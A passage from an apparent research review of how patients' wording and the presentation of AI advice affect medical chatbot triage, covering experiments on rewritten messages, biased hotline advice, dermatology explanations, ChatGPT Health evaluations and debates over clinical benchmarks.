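| Change to "stay at home" | −6 | −2 |
| Change to "come in" | 0 | +4 |
| Advised to come in, rewritten message | 63 | 23 |

Unnecessary visits rise from 21 to 23 and missed visits from 1 to 7, so both kinds of error increase. A count of changes alone suggests that patients are losing care, since eight answers change towards less care and four towards more. Much of that imbalance arises because 90 answers could only change towards less care, while 10 could only change towards more.

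This may be what happened in the real studies. The four models in the 2025 experiment strongly favoured care when MedPerturb's researchers questioned them directly, though they may have favoured it less in free-text replies.

Gourabathina and colleagues give examples in which rewriting a patient's message led models to recommend more care or less. One patient had stomach pain after a spicy lunch, and the physicians saw no need for tests. None of the five models recommended a test or other resource for the original message, but all five did after the rewrite added some hedging. Another patient, in treatment for cancer, had had pain and difficulty swallowing for a week. In the rewrite, the patient reported "some difficulty" and asked whether it was "likely" a side effect. Four of the five models then stopped recommending both a visit and a test, although the physicians wanted both for either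 version.

Newer models don't all lean towards recommending too much care, either. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on respiratory questions, with 150 responses from each. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of responses and too much in 5.3%, compared with 9.3% and 6.7% for Gemini 3.5 Flash and 13.3% and 7.3% for Grok 4.1. On the 50 high-risk responses from each model, the rate of too little urgency was 8% for ChatGPT, 16% for Gemini and 22% for Grok. In *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage*, by contrast, three public models recognised every urgent case but tended to send patients with milder problems for same-day or immediate evaluation. These results suggest that the direction of errors depends on the model and the kind of case, but they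 don't measure the effect of wording.

### Newer models and other kinds of wording

None of the models in the group's three studies was a leading one by late 2026. Other researchers have tested how patients' wording affects newer models and found mixed results, but they did not repeat the triage comparison with physicians.

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave each model summaries of clinical trials and a question in a positive or negative form, such as whether a treatment is safe or whether it is dangerous. Another model judged what each answer concluded from the evidence. Two answers agreed 76.2% of the time when the researchers asked the same positive question twice, and 72.0% of the time when they asked one positive and one negative question. The effect of framing was statistically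 significant but small compared with the disagreement between answers to identical questions. It grew in longer conversations in which the patient kept pressing the same view. There was no significant difference in the framing effect between technical and plain language.

In *MIRA*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) report the most relevant test of recent models. They wrote 60 low-risk health questions in English and Chinese, in formal and colloquial styles, and with signs of high or low health literacy (familiarity with medical terms and ideas). They put the resulting 4,320 prompts to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.6-Plus and Llama 3.3 70B. A smaller GPT model scored each answer from 1 (best) to 5 on how much useful medical content it left out.

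Colloquial style had almost no effect on this score, changing it by 0.003 points. Low-literacy wording made it worse for all five models, by 0.117 points on average. The answers left out more key information and gave fewer concrete next steps, but two medically trained reviewers found no factual errors in a sample of 230. The effect is small, and some of it may be a reasonable response to a vaguer question, because the high-literacy prompts also gave clearer context. When Xu and colleagues told the models to keep the medical content the same however the user writes, answers became more informative on average for Claude and Qwen, by about 8% and 6%, but slightly less informative for DeepSeek.

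Medical training does not reliably make a model's answers more stable when questions are reworded. Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models on rewrites of 200 medical questions. A second model checked the rewrites, and a clinician audited them. Some medical models were among the most stable, but others were no more stable than general models of the same family and size. The models' confidence was only weakly related to whether their answers changed.

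All of these tests count a change in the answer as a fault. *BayesBench* (2026) instead treats a patient's manner as useful information, because an anxious patient may exaggerate a symptom and a dismissive one may play it down. A good reader would correct for this when judging urgency. The models could often tell which kind of patient was writing, but they did not reliably correct their urgency ratings accordingly.

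## Studies of people who receive AI advice, and Ghassemi's warnings about chatbots

Ghassemi has also worked on experiments in which people see an AI's advice and then make the decision themselves. These experiments matter because a model's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it. The experiments on wording looked only at the model's output, and in the comparisons with clinicians, people and models answered separately.

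### Instructions and flags in a mental-health emergency

*Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022), with Ghassemi as last-listed author, describes an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts handled calls to a fictitious crisis hotline. Each participant read eight summaries about men in crisis and chose whether to send medical help or the police, with instructions to call the police only if the man might turn violent. The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as African-American or Caucasian, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim.

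One group decided without help. The others saw advice from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers had trained one version to suggest the police more often for African-American and Muslim men, and another to treat all the men alike. Training the biased version took only 2,000 short example sentences. Some participants got the advice as an instruction ("our model thinks you should call for police help"). Others saw a flag ("our model has flagged this call for risk of violence"), or no flag if the model detected no such risk.

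The table gives odds ratios for calling the police, where 1 means no difference between groups of men. For example, if clinicians called the police for 30% of the Caucasian men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called the police for about 40% of the African-American men.

| | No AI | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians: African-American vs Caucasian | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
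| Clinicians: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Non-experts: African-American vs Caucasian | 1.10 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Non-experts: Muslim vs religion not mentioned | 0.73 | 1.72 | 0.83 |

Only the four figures for biased instructions differ significantly from 1. Clinical experience gave little protection, and people who showed no detectable bias of their own made biased decisions once a model told them what to do. (Adam and colleagues caution that stating race and religion outright may not trigger the prejudices that a name or an accent would.)

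The researchers conclude that flags left people room to use their own judgement, though the results could also be described as people mostly ignoring the flags. An instruction from the biased model to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, while a flag from the same model had no detectable effect. Non-experts ignored the unbiased model's flags as well. Only clinicians who saw unbiased flags followed them to a significant degree, with an odds ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for unbiased instructions. So using flags helps protect people from a bad model but also reduces the influence of a good one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right, and the researchers analysed disparities between groups rather than the accuracy of the decisions.

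Ghassemi returned to the subject in a 2023 comment for *Nature Human Behaviour*, *Presentation matters for AI-generated clinical advice*, whose title summarizes the hotline result well.

### Explanations of right and wrong diagnoses

A larger study, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), tested how the explanation attached to a diagnosis affects the person reading it. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026, with Ghassemi as last author. The researchers showed 623 lay people photographs of skin and asked whether each showed melanoma or a harmless mole. An image classifier made the predictions, and the researchers chose the photographs so that it was right on ten and wrong on two for every participant. Some people saw only the prediction and its confidence. Others also saw a heat map of the regions that mattered to the prediction, a set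 of similar images, or a plain-language explanation by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V had to justify the classifier's prediction even when the prediction was wrong.

AI help raised lay people's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The next table breaks down the change, in percentage points.

| Shown with the prediction | Prediction right | Prediction wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
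| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

"We were just able to train very good AI models for this setting," Ghassemi said in Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, explaining why people gained overall even though a wrong prediction hurt more than a right one helped. The table makes it possible to estimate how good a model has to be. If *q* is the share of predictions that are right, the average change with an LLM explanation is

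13.4*q* − 21.1(1 − *q*)

which is zero when *q* is about 0.61. With only a confidence figure, the break-even point is about 0.63. On these numbers, the LLM explanation is the better choice for any model accurate enough to be worth showing at all. That is a kinder verdict than "double-edged sword" suggests, but it assumes that people would react in the same way to a less accurate model, and it counts a missed melanoma as no worse than a false alarm. Most of the improvement came from recognising harmless moles, so the main benefit was fewer false alarms. The overall differences between types of explanation were also not statistically significant, although the extra damage from a wrong LLM explanation, compared with a bare prediction, was.

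The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task, naming up to three possible diagnoses from a photograph alone. Without AI, their first choice was right 11.5% of the time. AI help raised that by 21.5 percentage points, and the AI's wrong predictions barely affected them. Xu and colleagues attribute this to expertise, which lets doctors check an explanation against what they already know.

This is plausible, but the comparison with lay people is uneven, because someone who is right 11.5% of the time has almost no accuracy to lose compared with someone who is right 70% of the time. To hold the task constant, the researchers gave it to 320 medical students, and a larger share of them than of the physicians were "deferential". But they defined a deferential participant as one who was right only on images that the AI also got right. A student who knows little about skin could meet that definition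 without trusting the AI at all. The definition also makes it less surprising that deferential lay people had lower accuracy before they saw any advice (65.8%, compared with 72.5% for the others). A more direct measure of deference would have been how often people abandoned a correct answer after seeing a wrong prediction.

Zewe's article says clinicians did best with a prediction and no explanation, but the 8-point advantage over LLM explanations was not statistically significant. With LLM explanations, physicians' confidence also matched their accuracy more closely. The order of events may matter more for doctors. When physicians saw the AI's answer and an LLM explanation before making their own diagnosis, the share who were deferential rose by 19 points, although final accuracy was similar in both orders.

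None of the participants read a patient's message or talked to a chatbot, so the study does not measure the effect of patients' wording. It is relevant to how patients respond to the advice they receive. If a typo or an anxious tone leads a model to give the wrong advice, a patient who sees only a fluent explanation of that advice will have difficulty noticing the mistake.

### Patients using chatbots on their own

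In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues tested actual conversations between people and language models. They gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, severe headache, and asked which conditions might be responsible and what to do. Participants answered the second question on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+ (a Cohere model that can search for information). A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most of them was internet search or their own knowledge.

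When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right course of action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group did about as well as these users at choosing what to do, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

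In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, partly because people left out symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the person added more symptoms later in only seven of those. People also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, about a third of them correct, and the conditions that people finally listed were hardly more accurate.

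One pair of conversations resembles the wording experiments. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The difference could be chance, so this pair alone can't show that wording was responsible. Across the whole study, missing information seems a much bigger problem than spelling, and experiments that alter complete messages can't detect the effect of missing information.

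### Emergencies and ordinary complaints in ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues published the first independent safety evaluation of it, *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 60 cases and tested each under 16 conditions, which varied details such as the patient's race or gender, whether a relative played down the symptoms, and whether the patient lacked insurance or transport. Three physicians set the correct level of urgency using guidelines from 56 medical societies.

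ChatGPT Health recommended care that wasn't urgent enough in 52% of the emergencies. According to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the tool handled strokes and severe allergic reactions well but did worse when the danger was less obvious. In an asthma case, it mentioned early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. It also directed people to a suicide hotline less reliably when they described a specific plan to harm themselves than in some lower-risk cases.

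DHInsights (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health also made many errors in the other direction, sending about 65% of non-urgent cases to a doctor. Summaries such as epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026) seem to present 35% and 48% as the error rates for non-urgent and emergency cases, but those figures make more sense as the shares the tool got right. A single tool can therefore recommend too little care for the sickest patients and too much for the healthiest.

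The odds of a shift towards less urgent care were 11.7 times as high when family or friends played down the symptoms. Race, gender and barriers to care had no significant effect, though 60 cases may be too few to reveal a small one. Reassurance from a relative is poor grounds for overruling the patient's own account of an emergency, even though the relative may have noticed something useful.

The test had an exam-like format, and critics have argued that this caused some of the failures. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) points out that the prompt required a single letter from A to D and did not allow clarifying questions. In the critics' own tests, more natural interaction raised accuracy by 6.4 points, and the models recognised diabetic ketoacidosis, an emergency that ChatGPT Health had missed, in every trial. The critics do not claim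 that natural conversation solves the problem, and Bean and colleagues' results give good reason to doubt that it does. An exam format may hide some of a model's ability, but its cases are also tidier and more complete than what a frightened person types.

OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians, made different errors in a similar test by Jia, Omar and colleagues, leaning towards caution (*OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, 2026). In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots also rated their own confidence. They gave a high rating 95.6% of the time, including for all 23 emergencies in which they recommended too little urgency, so a patient could not have used the ratings to spot the dangerous answers.

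### Ghassemi's call for audits, and the reply that the models are old

Ghassemi told MIT News in 2025 that the group's experiment on wording "is strong evidence that models must be audited before use in health care", and added that health care was already using the models. In a Boston Globe interview that Futurism reported, she said she loved developing AI systems but warned against "naïve deployments" that ignore the baggage in human data.

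Her later work is more specific about the evidence a model needs before it reaches patients. In *Benchmarks Do Not Measure Deployment Readiness in Clinical AI*, a position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers. They write that some health AI systems with excellent accuracy on past data have failed in practice, while others with modest scores have helped patients, so a high score cannot justify deployment. They would use benchmarks only to choose which models to study further, and then run prospective studies, which follow what happens when clinics use the tool. They also want policy changes that reward developers for producing this evidence. Ghassemi is the last-listed author.

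Bean and colleagues' data support the argument. Models sometimes scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition when fewer than 20% of the people using them got the matching scenario right. Simulated patients, played by an LLM in place of the participants, named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores did not predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

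Other researchers want to improve benchmarks rather than rely on them less. Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, argue that researchers can test whether a benchmark measures the real task it is meant to represent. *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (2026) attributes the gap between benchmark results and real use to unstated assumptions, such as that users will supply clear and complete information, but accepts that no benchmark can show whether some of these assumptions hold. The two sides differ little in practice, since checking a benchmark against real use requires the studies that Zhang and colleagues ask for. Their argument also applies to the Ghassemi group's own tests, because a model can pass MedPerturb and still fail with patients, or fail it without having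 harmed anyone.

In September 2026, Healthy ML announced another paper on the subject, *Avoiding Common Failures in AI for Health and Medicine*, in the journal *Cell*. It is by Olawale Salaudeen, Haoran Zhang, Eileen Kim, Karandeep Singh and Ghassemi. Salaudeen had already studied one way that a good average score can mislead. MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* gives the example of a model that learns to link a disease with an irrelevant marking on one hospital's X-rays. A check at that hospital would not reveal the fault, but the model misses the disease at a hospital that doesn't use the marking.

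Developers often reply to negative results by saying that the tested models are out of date. This is usually a fair point about error rates, since the hotline experiment used GPT-2, the skin study used GPT-4V, and Bean and colleagues collected their data in autumn 2024. It is a less convincing reply to Bean and colleagues' main finding, because their models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time when given the full scenario. Raising that to 100% would close only a small part of the gap between models and users. A newer model could close more of it by asking better questions and offering fewer wrong suggestions, but only a study with real users could confirm that. ChatGPT Health was about a month old when its evaluation appeared. Mount Sinai acknowledges that updates may change the tool's performance, which is a reason both to discount old audits and to repeat them.

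### Access to care and unequal treatment

"LLMs were not designed to prioritize patient medical care," Ghassemi said in a press statement quoted by Medical Economics. That is true of general chatbots, but people use them for health anyway. OpenAI reported that about 40 million people a day were using ChatGPT Health within weeks of its release. Many of them may have no doctor to ask, or face a long wait for one. For them, a chatbot should be compared with a search engine, a relative or no advice at all.

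The evidence on that comparison is mixed. In the skin study, lay people made better decisions with AI than without it. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, people did no better with chatbots than with their usual sources, and both groups tended to underestimate how serious the problem was. The ChatGPT Health evaluation had no comparison group of patients deciding alone, so we can't tell from its 52% figure, though alarming, whether the tool makes people less safe. Its researchers don't advise people to give up such tools, but they do advise anyone with worsening or worrying symptoms, such as chest pain or shortness of breath, to seek care directly.

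In the statement that Medical Economics quoted, Ghassemi also warned against building a health care system that serves only some groups of patients well. The present system doesn't treat all groups equally well either. In the skin study, physicians working without AI were about 4.6 points less accurate on dark skin than on light skin, and with AI the gap was 2.9 points. Among lay people, the gap fell from about 3.3 points to 1.7. The gaps among physicians were not statistically significant, but the direction is encouraging. The improvement took deliberate work, because the researchers had trained their classifiers to perform similarly across skin tones. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Matthew Groh and others in which an assistant with 84% accuracy narrowed physicians' skin-tone gap, while one with 47% accuracy widened it. Clinicians' biases are therefore a good argument for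 using AI only if it has been carefully tested.

Ghassemi has argued that researchers should direct medical AI at gaps in care instead of small improvements on tasks that doctors already do well. In August 2026, she told MIT News that she wanted AI to "upskill or fill in gaps where users are missing subtle presentations". The skin study offers some support for this, since the AI tended to do better than people when the signs of disease were subtle, but it tended to do worse when symptoms were atypical. Zewe's article suggests asking users for their own diagnosis first and then having the AI point out other possibilities.

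That suits a clinician better than a patient who has no diagnosis to offer. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, lead author Orson Xu proposes that a chatbot should help patients arrive at an appointment with their observations, the remaining uncertainties and a list of questions, and tell them plainly when not to rely on its answer. This would make it easier for a doctor to correct a wrong explanation, but it would do little for people who turned to a chatbot because they couldn't get an appointment.
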